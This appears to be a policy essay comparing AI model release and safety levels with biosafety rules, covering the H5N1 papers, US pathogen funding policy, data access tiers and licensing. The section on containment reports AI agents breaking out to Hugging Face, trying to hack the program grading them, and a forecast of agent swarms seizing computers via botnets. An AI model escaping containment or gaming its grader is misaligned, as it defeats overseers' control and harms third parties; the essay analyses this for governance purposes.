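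A rule that binds everyone would solve the problem more directly. In the table, it would move both companies from 0 points to 6. Anthropic favours such a rule and recommends that countries try to use similar standards. A company's support for the rule is weak evidence of its motive, since a company that cared only about profit would also prefer 6 points to 0. Such a company might also hope that smaller competitors could not afford to comply. Anthropic, however, says the rules should spare small developers unnecessary work.

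### Does withholding concentrate power?

Withholding models would leave a few companies in control of powerful technology, even if every company did it purely for safety. In his Stanford interview, Sutskever described this as the main argument for openness, since people may reasonably want everyone to be able to use a very powerful AI.

Part of this worry is that when Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners, it also chose whose software would get the best inspection. Fort warns that presenting one model as uniquely capable could "concentrate a critical defensive capability behind a single API", especially if it discourages other organisations from using the tools they already have.

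Secrecy also concentrates knowledge. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist at Columbia University who is building open versions of AlphaFold, considers IsoDDE a major advance but says "we know nothing of the details". Other scientists therefore have to rediscover what Isomorphic already knows, and they cannot easily find its mistakes.

A withheld model could help its owner pull further ahead. Suppose a company is four months ahead of its competitors and uses its secret model to double its pace of research. In a year it makes two years' progress while the others make one, so its lead grows from four months to sixteen. Such a company might not need to sell its best model, and customers would lose the influence they have over a company that wants their money.

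The political danger is that a company or government could use abilities nobody else has against people who cannot defend themselves. Its leaders might also make bad decisions for everyone, with few people in a position to object. Even inside Anthropic, fewer employees now have to be shown the complete risk reports. Until July 2026 the company had to give them to all staff with ordinary clearance. It now has to give them to at least 200 employees, while the others get a version with a few deletions. Anthropic says some of the material is too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company, which may well be true.

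Publishing everything would spread this power, but it would also give it to people who want to do harm. Sutskever thought it would be "obviously irresponsible" to publish a model capable enough, for example, to set up a biological laboratory by itself, doing the paperwork, renting the space and hiring the technicians. Power would also still be unequal, because a company with a hundred times as many chips can run about a hundred times as many copies of a model.

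Developers can share some of the power without publishing the weights, for example by giving independent scientists access and letting outside reviewers see the full evidence. How urgently others need this depends partly on how long they would take to build a comparable model. By early 2026, less than two years after AlphaFold 3 was announced, open models had come close to matching it. Researchers may find it much harder to catch up with a company that uses a secret model to do its research.

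## How has biology handled dangerous information?

Biosafety levels cover a virus that a laboratory can keep in a sealed room, but not a published description of how to alter it, which can't be contained that way. Even the broader rules that NIH proposed in August 2026 define biohazards as physical things: disease-causing microbes, genetically altered cells and organisms, and toxins. Biologists have dealt with dangerous publications separately and less firmly, mainly through advice to journals and conditions on research grants. A published AI model is closer to such a publication than to a virus, because anyone can copy it and it can't be recalled.

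### The bird flu papers

By 2011, the bird flu virus H5N1 had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person, and nobody knew whether it could evolve to do so. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use in place of people in flu experiments. The US government funded both projects. Fouchier's team sent its paper to the journal Science, and Kawaoka's went to Nature.

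American officials asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review the papers. The board advises the government on research that others could misuse, but it had no legal power over what the journals printed. In December 2011 it voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The board wanted the journals to print the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* adds that authorised researchers were to receive the full version. Withholding the results of publicly funded research at such a late stage because of possible misuse was unprecedented, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*.

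The board's plan resembled what OpenAI did with GPT-2 eight years later, when it published a paper but withheld the full model. The plan came too late to keep the main result secret, because Fouchier's team had announced at a conference in September that such a virus was possible. That news might have been enough to make others try to create one.

In January 2012 the two lead researchers and 37 colleagues agreed to stop this kind of work for 60 days, much as Berg and other biologists had paused some genetic engineering before the Asilomar conference. They extended the pause and ended it a year after it began.

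Meanwhile, the researchers presented unpublished data and clarified their results at a World Health Organization meeting. They then revised both papers, and the board met again in March. This time it voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further corrections.

NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains the reversal. Most members now thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to misuse the work in the near future. They also expected the results to help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. And they feared other countries would cooperate less on flu if the United States seemed to be hiding useful information. Some of their evidence came from a classified briefing.

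The six who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper had read the same revised version and thought it would directly help someone misuse the virus. They also doubted that health officials could make much use of the results soon, because existing monitoring was too slow to detect a highly transmissible flu before it spread. Biologists had no agreed test to settle the disagreement.

In April 2012 the government accepted the board's advice (*Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins*, 2012). Both papers appeared that year.

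Both sides on the board agreed that the government needed a way to share sensitive results only with people who had a legitimate use for them. No workable system existed, and setting one up raised difficult legal questions, so the practical choice in 2012 was between publishing for everyone and keeping useful information from health officials. The board also concluded that somebody should consider the risks of such research early, rather than when a paper is ready to print.

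### From journals to research grants

Later American rules followed that advice and focused on funding. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025) traces them up to 2024. The last row comes from the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

| Date | Research covered | What the rule did |
|---|---|---|
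| March 2012 | Work with any of 15 listed microbes and toxins that could have one of seven dangerous results | Told funding agencies to weigh risks and benefits and review a safety plan |
| February 2013 | Work expected to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals | Required the health department to check seven conditions before NIH could fund it |
| October 2014 | Work expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous | Paused federal funding |
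| December 2017 | Work expected to produce any virus or other microbe likely to cause a severe pandemic | Ended the health department's pause and introduced a review against eight criteria |
| May 2024 | Both the 2012 and the 2017 categories | Combined the rules into one policy |
| July 2026 | Work with a substantial risk of one of seven dangerous results and serious harm to society | Banned federal funding |

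The 2014 pause followed accidents at government laboratories, including one in which staff contaminated samples of a mild flu virus with H5N1. By then, the dispute had shifted from publication to whether researchers should create such viruses at all.

Epstein thinks the most important condition in the 2013 rules was that the virus could also arise in nature. Without this condition, researchers might create a virus that would otherwise never have threatened anyone, then justify the work as preparation for that threat. The 2017 rules kept a version of the condition, but the 2024 policy dropped it.

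The stricter reviews were also rare. The health department examined only four projects in seven years under its 2017 rules. It approved two with changes, funded only the less risky parts of another, and rejected the fourth. Yet in a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of 361 said their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Some may have misunderstood the definition or worked at the same institution, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the rules missed relevant work.

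The 2026 policy replaces all of these rules. A new independent board must review research that might fall into the banned category, and should normally give its advice within 90 days. If a funded project unexpectedly enters that category, the researchers must stop and report it within 24 hours. Those who fail to recognise and report it can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The ban still doesn't cover privately funded work, although the government says it will look at ways to include it.

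The policy is much more lenient on publication. Journal editors "could consider" reviewing risky papers more strictly, but they do not have to. The government has more influence over researchers it funds, whose safety plans may have to limit information sharing.

CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology thought the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some supporters of tighter rules feared that the vague wording would cause confusion. The wording does leave unclear how strict the ban is. The policy prohibits funding for the most dangerous category, but a footnote adds that the possible benefits for vaccines and treatments should be weighed against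 the harm.

Agencies had until mid-November to issue detailed guidance, and research institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. A May 2025 order suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous work of this kind, and each agency's suspension continues until the new arrangements are ready.

The White House's policy on high-risk life sciences research mostly exempts purely computational work. A scientist may use federal money to develop an AI model that designs new microbes, unless the project involves a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. The policy applies once a researcher proposes to make the microbe. For computational work, the government will instead set up a group to monitor AI in biology, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). The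 policy therefore puts firm controls on the physical step, as biosafety levels do, and leaves the design stage largely to the people who build the models.

### Does publishing help attackers or defenders more?

The six dissenters on the flu board were making the general point that information protects people only if defenders can act on it. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) turned this point into a method for judging whether a publication would increase or decrease misuse.

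How much a publication helps attackers depends partly on whether they would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they are able to use it. It makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. Who these people are depends on what the researcher publishes. A new idea mostly helps experts who were already close to it, code helps people with less skill, and a model's weights help those who could not afford to train one.

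Defenders also benefit only if the knowledge is new to them and they can use it. They need a defence that works, enough people to develop it, and an affordable way to get it to everyone who needs it. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that fields differ in whether they meet these conditions.

A programmer who learns of a software flaw can often fix it within weeks. The fix removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Attackers may well find the flaw on their own. Publishing the flaw therefore often improves security, at least after the developer has had time to prepare a fix.

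Knowing how to make a virus does not necessarily help anyone stop it. Shevlane and Dafoe give the example of HIV, which still had no vaccine decades after its discovery. Publication is easier to defend when researchers can develop a treatment reasonably quickly.

**AI.** Misuse often exploits ordinary human habits, such as recognising people by voice, which no software update can change. In one case, criminals used a cloned voice to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. Software that detects fake voices might help, but it could require monitoring everyone's calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it.

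Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in a significant share of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. They were warning against copying the habits of one field into another. They did not weigh the other benefits of open science, so their conclusion is not a general argument for secrecy. OpenAI had called its staged release of GPT-2 an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students who replicated the model, used the same comparison against OpenAI, arguing that delays for software flaws often last only about a month.

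Physical locks show what can go wrong when a security flaw is published. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. Locksmiths called this irresponsible. The only complete fix was to stop using master keys, which would have meant changing locks by hand in buildings all over the world.

Since 2020, software has come to look more like locks, because AI models can now find flaws faster than volunteers can repair them. Each flaw may still be easy to fix, but the argument for disclosure also depends on having enough people to fix them.

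Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse that another group will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what they would want the whole field to do. This conflicts with the marginal-risk test, which better predicts what one release will change, but under which every developer can use the others as a reason not to wait.

### Biological models without dangerous viruses

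Some developers train AI models on DNA or proteins in much the same way as others train language models on text. These models can predict the effect of a mutation or design a new protein. Evo 2, for example, learned from about nine trillion letters of DNA from all the main branches of life.

The developers of one genome model deliberately left out of its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, animals and plants. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, left out viral proteins. As a result, both models did worse on tasks involving viruses. But *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) concludes from later tests that leaving out data is not enough by itself, because further training can restore some of the missing ability.

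These exclusions were voluntary. Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, said developers had no expert guidance on which data were dangerous and had to make their best guess (Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026).

Few developers seem to restrict access according to risk. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that found 1,107 AI tools for biology in 76 countries and examined 57 of the most advanced. Of the tools it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open, and tools with more potential for misuse were no harder to obtain than others. Google DeepMind is a partial exception, since it gives AlphaFold 3's weights only to academic scientists who ask for them. Anthropic's general-purpose model Fable 5 sent most biology questions to a weaker model, so a scientist could face more obstacles asking a chatbot about viruses than downloading a specialised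 tool.

In January 2026, Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello proposed a more consistent system in a report for NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats. They sort biological AI tools into four levels of risk. Anyone could use the safest tools without a check, while users of the riskiest would have to document their project and have their institution oversee it. Developers could often provide hosted access, which would also spare users from running the model themselves.

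*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by an academic at the University of Virginia, praises the report but points out a practical problem. Universities promote scientists partly for publishing papers, code and weights, and it took years to persuade promotion committees to value software at all. Most committees would give little credit for a carefully restricted release, and a small laboratory would also have to pay to keep a restricted-access service running. A company can charge its users for this work, but many of the newest biological models come from academic laboratories.

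Another approach is to check what people try to build. In June 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic were among the signers of an open letter asking lawmakers to require screening and record-keeping for online orders of synthetic DNA, Nextgov reports. Screening could catch a dangerous order whether the sequence was designed with a hosted model, a downloaded one or no AI.

### Five levels for data

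If people can restore a model's missing abilities with data from the internet, controlling that data may help. In February 2026, *Science* published a proposal for five "Biosecurity Data Levels" (BDLs). *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke et al., 2026) sets out the same levels in detail. At a conference marking 50 years since Asilomar, more than 100 researchers had endorsed the general idea of data controls.

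| Level | Data covered | Who could use it | Examples of controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Almost all biological data | Anyone | None required |
| BDL-1 | Genomes and protein structures of viruses that infect people, animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Users with managed access | Records of use, download limits |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as which species a virus can infect, for viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Users with a verified identity | Physical security keys, hidden marks that identify leaked copies |
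| BDL-3 | Data on how easily viruses that infect people spread, how ill they make people, and whether they resist immunity or treatment | Users with approval for a particular purpose | A secure computing environment, decoy data |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants more dangerous than known natural ones, for viruses that could cause human pandemics | Users screened in advance | The above, with stricter identity checks |

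The name "BDL" comes from biosafety levels, but Bloomfield and colleagues stress that there is no other connection. A BDL depends on how much the data would help an AI model learn something dangerous, so an experiment in a BSL-3 laboratory does not automatically produce BDL-3 data.

At the two highest levels, researchers would work in a secure environment like those already used for medical records. In England, for instance, researchers send their programs to OpenSAFELY, which runs them on patients' data and releases only checked results. If researchers trained a model on the most hazardous virus data, its weights would also have to stay in the secure environment. This is structured access applied to data, and it could provide the controlled sharing that the flu board wanted in 2012.

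Data providers would check users, and a new Pathogen Data Board would write the rules. The board would be independent of the agencies that fund research and would include experts in AI, biology, security, law and ethics. Scientists would propose a level for their data before collecting it, and a local or regional committee would review the proposal by a fixed deadline. The board would examine the most worrying experiments, and scientists could appeal to another independent body. Unlike most American biosafety rules, the system would also apply to privately funded researchers.

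Bloomfield and colleagues designed their proposal partly to avoid the faults of earlier rules, which they criticise for asking scientists to judge vague questions, such as whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated". Their own draft levels use the same phrase, though they want the board to replace it with precise lists of virus families, types of data and quantities, which will be difficult. Epstein defends the phrase, arguing that anyone who reviews an experiment in advance has to anticipate its results somehow.

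The proposal also depends on an uncertain assumption about how models learn. Bloomfield and colleagues expect the greatest danger from data that link a virus's genes to its behaviour, which are expensive to produce and therefore easier to control. But some models have predicted how well viruses would do from genetic sequences alone. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that if future models can learn most of what they need from sequences alone, the levels would protect the wrong data.

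The controls would cover only new data, because nobody can withdraw what is already on the internet. They would also need support from every country with major biological laboratories, since one open database abroad could undo them. Some of the proposed technology is unfinished. Hidden marks in genetic data may not survive editing, and secure computers large enough to train AI models would be expensive. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to pay for a shared system so that small laboratories can comply.

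Outbreaks would be the hardest test, because scientists most urgently need to share data on a new virus when it is most dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any virus causing a serious outbreak. This exception seems right, but it would have to take effect within days, and the data would remain public after the outbreak ended.

If controls on access to dangerous data worked, developers could publish more models. A biological model trained without that data would be safer to release if outsiders could not easily get the data and retrain the model on it. Restricting a small amount of data might do less harm to open science than restricting every model that could learn from it.

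## Where does the comparison with biosafety hold, and where does it fail?

Anyone who has an AI model's weights can copy them, as they could a published paper. But a running model can also do things its developer did not expect, which makes it more like a microbe. The comparison with biosafety therefore holds better for some properties of a model than for others.

### Is the hazard known before work begins?

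A laboratory usually knows which organisms it is handling. Before it receives a sample of tuberculosis bacteria, it can look up how they spread, how ill they make people and which drugs work against them, and then choose its precautions.

An AI developer learns most of what a model can do by training and then testing it. Developers can roughly forecast a model's abilities from the amount of computing used to train it, but Z.ai did not expect GLM-5.3 to be so good at hacking. The danger can also grow after release, even if nobody changes the model. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe a "composition problem", in which two pieces of research that seem harmless separately allow serious misuse when combined. A model that cannot break into a computer by itself might be able to do so with a tool that someone else publishes a year later.

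Biologists face similar uncertainty with engineered microbes. Anderson-Samways and Acharya (2023), in *Catching bugs*, look for lessons about regulating AI in the US select agent programme, which licenses laboratories that hold listed microbes and toxins. They think the programme handles uncertain risks poorly because its list covers microbes already known to be dangerous, while the worst pandemic might come from an engineered virus that does not exist yet. Even experts disagree about how dangerous such a virus would be.

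They prefer Canada's system. Canada also keeps a list of known dangerous microbes, but it requires a licence for potentially dangerous work with new, engineered ones too. Applicants have to assess their project's risks and plan how to control them. An AI developer could do something similar before a training run.

The comparison is therefore poor for routine work with a familiar bacterium and fairly good for an experiment with an unpredictable result, such as the one that made H5N1 spread between ferrets. Biologists still disagree about how to regulate such experiments, so AI developers have no agreed rules to copy.

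### Can anyone define and measure the levels?

Risk groups rank microbes by a few things doctors can observe, mainly how severe the disease is and whether a treatment exists. The harm they measure is always an infection, but an AI model can do harm in many ways. A model that is good at biology may be poor at hacking, so a single level has to combine largely unrelated abilities. This was one reason Anthropic loosened its AI Safety Levels.

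According to *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026), a Chinese framework also grades AI risks, sorting them into five tiers and placing applications that design pathogens in the "major" or "especially major" tier. Grading an application is easier than grading a general-purpose model, but it requires knowing what people will use the model for.

Anderson-Samways and Acharya compare two ways of writing safety rules. A checklist names the precautions, so an inspector can tick them off. It suits hazards that people understand and know how to control, needs less expertise from inspectors, and helps experts remember steps they might forget. A risk-based rule requires people to assess what could go wrong in a particular case, which suits new hazards but takes better judgement.

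They recommend using both for AI. They suggest keeping the checklist private or changing it often, since a company could prepare for one it has seen. Surprise inspections work in laboratories but might achieve less with AI, because a developer can train a model to do well on a test regardless of when the inspector arrives.

The American biosafety manual relies less on its four levels than people outside biology might expect. Its foreword calls "protocol-driven risk assessment" the core principle, because no single document can cover every combination of risks and precautions. According to training material from Michigan State University, the sixth edition removed the words "should" and "must" from the recommendations for each level.

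In 2026, Anthropic stopped listing controls for future models and asked for arguments about risk instead, which moved it closer to how biologists work. But a biologist who argues for a lower biosafety level usually starts from a published recommendation for the microbe, based on years of experience with it, while an AI developer starts mostly from its own recent tests.

### Who sets the level and checks compliance?

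For most microbes, researchers propose a biosafety level and a local committee reviews it. The BMBL manual has no inspectors of its own, according to the Michigan State material.

The select agent programme is much stricter. An organisation needs a licence to hold a listed microbe. According to Anderson-Samways and Acharya, inspectors visit before the licence is granted, before each renewal every three years, and at least once in between, often without warning. From 2003 to 2016, the programme suspended or revoked the registrations of 10 organisations. About 300 were registered in 2016.

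The programme must also approve certain experiments in advance, including some that would make a microbe resistant to drugs. Between 2014 and 2021 it received 113 requests, decided that 20 fell under this rule, and refused eight. Anderson-Samways and Acharya take the refusals as evidence that the rule prevents risky work. That is reasonable, although nobody can know whether any of the eight experiments would have caused an accident.

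AI developers mostly set their own safety levels and check their own compliance. No American law requires a company to get a licence before training a dangerous model, as a laboratory must before it acquires anthrax bacteria. The government does test some models by agreement, and in June the Commerce Department used export law to stop access to Fable 5. An opinion article from Common Dreams therefore slightly overstates the case when it argues that the United States has no licensing, no independent testing before release and no legal authority to halt frontier AI.

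The article argues for licences on the grounds that compensation cannot work for the worst harms. A court can make a chemical company pay for an explosion, but no company could pay for a global catastrophe.

In everyday work, both fields leave much of the judgement to the institution doing the research. They differ most where the danger is greatest, because biology has licences and government inspectors for its most dangerous known microbes. A similar system for AI would need qualified inspectors. Anderson-Samways and Acharya found that the select agent programme mostly had them, but expect governments to have more trouble hiring AI experts.

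### Can the thing be useful without leaving the building?

The strongest objection to the comparison is that scientists can get most of the value of a dangerous microbe while keeping it in the lab, but most of a model's value comes from people outside the company using it.

Suppose 20 researchers study the Ebola virus in a BSL-4 lab and discover how it enters human cells. They publish the result, and another team uses it to develop a vaccine. Thousands of people benefit without needing access to the live virus. The precautions make the research slower and more expensive, but the public still gets the results.

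Suppose a company keeps an AI model in the building. A programmer who wants to find a mistake in her code needs to send the code to the model, and a biologist who wants advice on his experiment needs to describe it to the model. If only the company's employees can use the model, these people lose nearly all the benefit.

An official at a high-containment laboratory told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that the danger from cars or financial products comes from the finished product, while the danger from select agents comes from something researchers handle along the way. An AI model is dangerous in both ways, since thieves can steal it during development and customers can misuse it afterwards. Biosafety levels deal only with the danger during development.

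Restricting a model is therefore often closer to controlling the supply of a product. Pharmacists check prescriptions and keep records to get strong painkillers to patients and keep them from dealers. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) follows similar reasoning. It sets out how to verify users and argues that managing access also gives developers a basis for overseeing how people use a tool.

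Because of this difference, excessive caution can do more harm with AI models than in a laboratory. A laboratory that works at BSL-3 when BSL-2 would be enough wastes time and money, while a developer that withholds a harmless model keeps it from everyone who would have used it. The manual's advice to consider extra safeguards when information is lacking is sensible in a laboratory, but following it for every new model could deprive the public of substantial benefits.

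Extra safeguards burden researchers in biology too. Anderson-Samways and Acharya cite surveys from 2004 and 2005 in which more than 20% of select agent researchers said the rules affected their ability to collaborate, and about 40% said they had used research money for security upgrades. One scientist faced a year's wait for registration. The evidence on whether the rules have held back research overall is contradictory.

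Commercial pressure also makes a model harder to contain. A company could start earning money from an unreleased model at any time, whereas a laboratory has no commercial reason to release Ebola.

Biology has controls on supply, such as the FBI checks and transfer rules for select agents. These rules are mainly for biosecurity, and trusted access programmes for AI resemble them more than they resemble the biosafety levels that Anthropic's AI Safety Levels are named after.

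The best reply to the objection is that a company can share a model's results without releasing the model. In November 2026, an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that came from work with an unreleased version of Claude, and any mathematician can use the proof. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to fix 271 flaws, making Firefox safer for people who had never had access to the model. Hosted access extends the benefits to many more users, because the company sends them answers and keeps the weights.

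This reply works well when one good answer helps everyone, as a proof or a vaccine does. It works less well when people need help with their own problems, unless they have hosted access. The people with access also choose which problems to work on, and may not choose the ones that matter most to everyone else.

A model's answers can also be more dangerous to release than a typical research paper. A working exploit is dangerous in itself, and a customer with enough answers can train an imitation of the model. Containment describes well how a company should protect the weights, but it is little help in deciding who should be allowed to ask the model questions or which ones it should answer.

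### How does it copy, and can anyone recall it?

A virus copies itself inside the people it infects and can spread without anyone intending it. Model weights normally need a person to copy them and a computer to run them, so a leaked model does no harm until someone uses it.

A leak of model weights may do less immediate damage than the escape of a contagious virus, but it is harder to reverse. Health workers can sometimes stop an outbreak, as they did after the SARS virus escaped from a laboratory in Beijing in 2004. Infections also end when patients recover or die, and many survivors become immune. Copies of a model, however, do not wear out, and nobody can find them all.

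Theft of a model or code is also harder to notice than theft of a microbe. Laboratories have to keep inventories of their select agents, so a missing tube is a warning sign, while a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. But the difference is limited, because a thief could also take a trace of a microbe from a tube and grow more. In both fields, controlling access matters more than taking inventory.

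A hosted model is much easier to recall than an escaped microbe, since the provider can switch it off. If the weights are to be published, the most a developer can do is delay their release. Ovadya and Whittlestone suggest that a delay might give society time to strengthen its defences against misuse, which they call a "sociotechnical immune system". A body usually begins to fight an infection automatically, but someone has to write each software patch and persuade people to install it.

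### Can it act against its containment?

Bacteria can evolve resistance to a disinfectant and a virus can adapt to a new host, but microbes do not plan or search for a way out of a laboratory. So a laboratory that has tested its doors and air filters can expect them to work about as well against the next microbe.

Unlike a pathogen, an AI agent can look for a way out of containment, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes these agents as a swarm whose members sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast comes from the head of Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI,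 though he says similar, less severe incidents have happened there too.

The biggest technical difference between the two kinds of containment is probably that an AI model may understand the precautions and work around them. A barrier that holds one model may fail against the next, so developers have to strengthen it as their models improve. The closest danger in biology is a dishonest employee who knows the precautions and evades them. Background checks and close supervision are therefore better comparisons for this problem than sealed rooms.

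The difference has also grown since Anthropic named its safety levels in 2023. Amodei writes that the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He thinks studying their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

He proposes giving outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees so that they can check the containment of current models. His precedent is banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff.

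### Do precautions relax as the evidence improves?

Biologists have often relaxed precautions when a danger turned out to be smaller than they had feared, as NIH did for genetic engineering from 1978 onwards. A smaller example is *Coxiella burnetii*, the select agent that causes Q fever. According to ABSA International, the current manual describes one purified strain as exempt from the select agent rules and safe to use at BSL-2. Exemptions can go wrong, as the death of the Chicago geneticist from a weakened strain of plague showed, but they are a sensible way to avoid treating every strain like the most dangerous one.

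AI developers do something similar. OpenAI published larger versions of GPT-2 after finding no strong evidence of misuse, and Anthropic applies looser cybersecurity rules to Claude Opus 5 than to Fable 5. Better defences can also justify looser rules. A patch protects a computer from one kind of attack much as a vaccine protects a person from one disease.

A microbe usually changes little over the years scientists spend studying it, but AI companies replace their models every few months. Evidence that one model is safe may not apply to its successor.

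AI companies also have reasons other than safety evidence to relax precautions. Anthropic withdrew its unconditional promise to pause partly because its competitors might not pause. A university's safety committee would struggle to justify relaxing its precautions for tuberculosis bacteria by pointing out that a rival university had done so.

Biologists can tighten the rules again if they relax them too far. After the eradication of smallpox, most laboratories destroyed or gave up their samples of the virus, and today only two, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold it. An AI company could similarly restrict access to a hosted model again, but not to one whose weights it has published.

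### Which parts of biosafety could AI rules copy?

Parts of the American biosafety manual could be useful for AI even if its four levels are not. Its short summaries of known microbes describe the main hazards and recommend precautions. A regulator could publish similar summaries for AI models, so that a hospital or school would know which uses need extra care. Developers already publish reports on their own models, but outside experts would write these summaries, as they do for microbes.

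The manual's six-step risk assessment could also be adapted, with an outside review before training begins and further reviews as the model changes. But laboratory staff have a personal reason to follow advice, because a careless worker may be the first to fall ill. An AI researcher who skips a safety test is less likely to be the first victim, so AI rules may need to be legally binding.

Near-miss reporting seems easier for AI labs to copy. Tradeline, which covers the planning of research buildings, reports that Colorado State University has collected near-miss reports for at least a decade without punishing the people who file them. A staff member at the university thinks this has probably prevented accidents. Such a system might have alerted OpenAI's security team to the agents' forbidden internet access in May, weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face.

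Anderson-Samways and Acharya would copy the licensing system. They suggest requiring licences during development as well as before release, but only for high-risk activities. If nobody can judge a model's risk with enough confidence, they suggest adding several independent layers of protection, or slowing or pausing development.

GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* instead applies biosafety to the laboratories that use AI. It predicts that AI will let more people attempt advanced experiments, including hobbyists and poorly funded laboratories, which could lead to more accidents. It therefore proposes requiring some proof of biosafety training or standards before people can use models with high-risk biological abilities. It also proposes a central register of accidents and near misses, and rules for when automated laboratories must stop an experiment for review.

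This proposal avoids most of the problems with comparing models to microbes, because the laboratories handle real microbes. But it depends on controlled access, since someone who had downloaded a suitable model could use it without the certificate.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *On AI, let’s not replicate the gain-of-function failures* draws the opposite lesson from biology. It argues that the US government lacked adequate safeguards when it funded gain-of-function research, which gives microbes new or stronger abilities, and that it should not make the same mistake with AI. A regulator could follow both lessons by copying the daily routines of a good laboratory but not the slow and patchy oversight of dangerous experiments.

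### A virologist's complaint

The virologist Angela Rasmussen thinks the comparison makes AI companies look bad. In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons* (2026), she retells a series of AI incidents as if virology laboratories had caused them.

In her version, a new virus leaks from "Lab 1" and infects a competing laboratory, and another reaches Europe. Nobody notices because the viruses do not make anyone very ill, and Lab 1 admits this only when its victims are about to report it. "Lab 2" also has leaks, and it boasts that it can engineer viruses so dangerous that only a few other powerful laboratories may know about them. Lab 1's viruses then escape again and infect the government of Australia. Two more laboratories announce leaks, and then Labs 1 and 2 say they have had thousands.

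Between these episodes, an imagined member of the public reacts to the news, first wanting an investigation, then stricter government regulation, and eventually an end to self-regulation. Rasmussen argues that people would demand all this of virologists but have not insisted on it for AI companies. She stresses that real virologists work under institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules, and that they "are not allowed to take catastrophic risks".

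The story overstates the similarity, because a computer that an AI agent has broken into does not normally infect others. But her question about who should oversee the companies does not depend on that detail.

Rasmussen's description of her own field is somewhat generous. Gillum and Vogel (2022) objected that, outside a few areas such as select agents, many American policies on potential pandemic pathogens were only guidelines without enforceable penalties. The July 2026 policy has penalties, but not for privately funded work. Her contrast is therefore strongest for select agents and much weaker for a private company working with an unlisted virus.

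*Regulate or die!* (Honigsbaum, 2026) reports on a September dispute over cases in which researchers had used Claude to modify viruses, including bird flu. Rasmussen wrote that AI companies wanted people to worry about "imaginary bioweapons" so that nobody would examine the safety of their products, and called this an attempt to evade regulation.

Kristian Andersen, another virologist, dismissed many of the cases as basic research with frightening names. He was more concerned that a company like Anthropic can decide that a type of research is dangerous and shut it down. An AI company can therefore end up regulating biologists without a comparable regulator overseeing it.

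Amodei has since responded to the charge of self-regulation, though not to Rasmussen directly. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) reports his view that self-regulation by big technology companies is not "a complete solution". He argues that a single careless company could put the public at risk, even if the others were careful.

He wants mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and he wants the government to be able to block the training and internal use of dangerous models as well as their release. A company trying to evade regulation would be unlikely to ask for this. These rules would make AI regulation more like the select agent programme, which also covers work that stays inside the laboratory. But none of them is law yet, so Rasmussen's criticism still applies.

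Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning that competition. A rule that slows every company equally could help the leader stay ahead. This is a good reason to have people outside the industry set the details of the rules, even if the leading company has proposed sensible principles.

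### Two rival comparisons

The custom in computer security is to tell a software developer about a flaw privately and publish the details later. Ovadya and Whittlestone list this practice, and the organisations that coordinate such warnings, alongside biosafety.

This custom explains better than biosafety does why Anthropic and Z.ai gave their models to defenders first, and why a developer might withhold a model for weeks and then release it. But a patch can fix a single flaw, while a capable model can keep finding new ones. The custom also offers little guidance on biological weapons, because nobody can quickly fix the human body's vulnerability to them.

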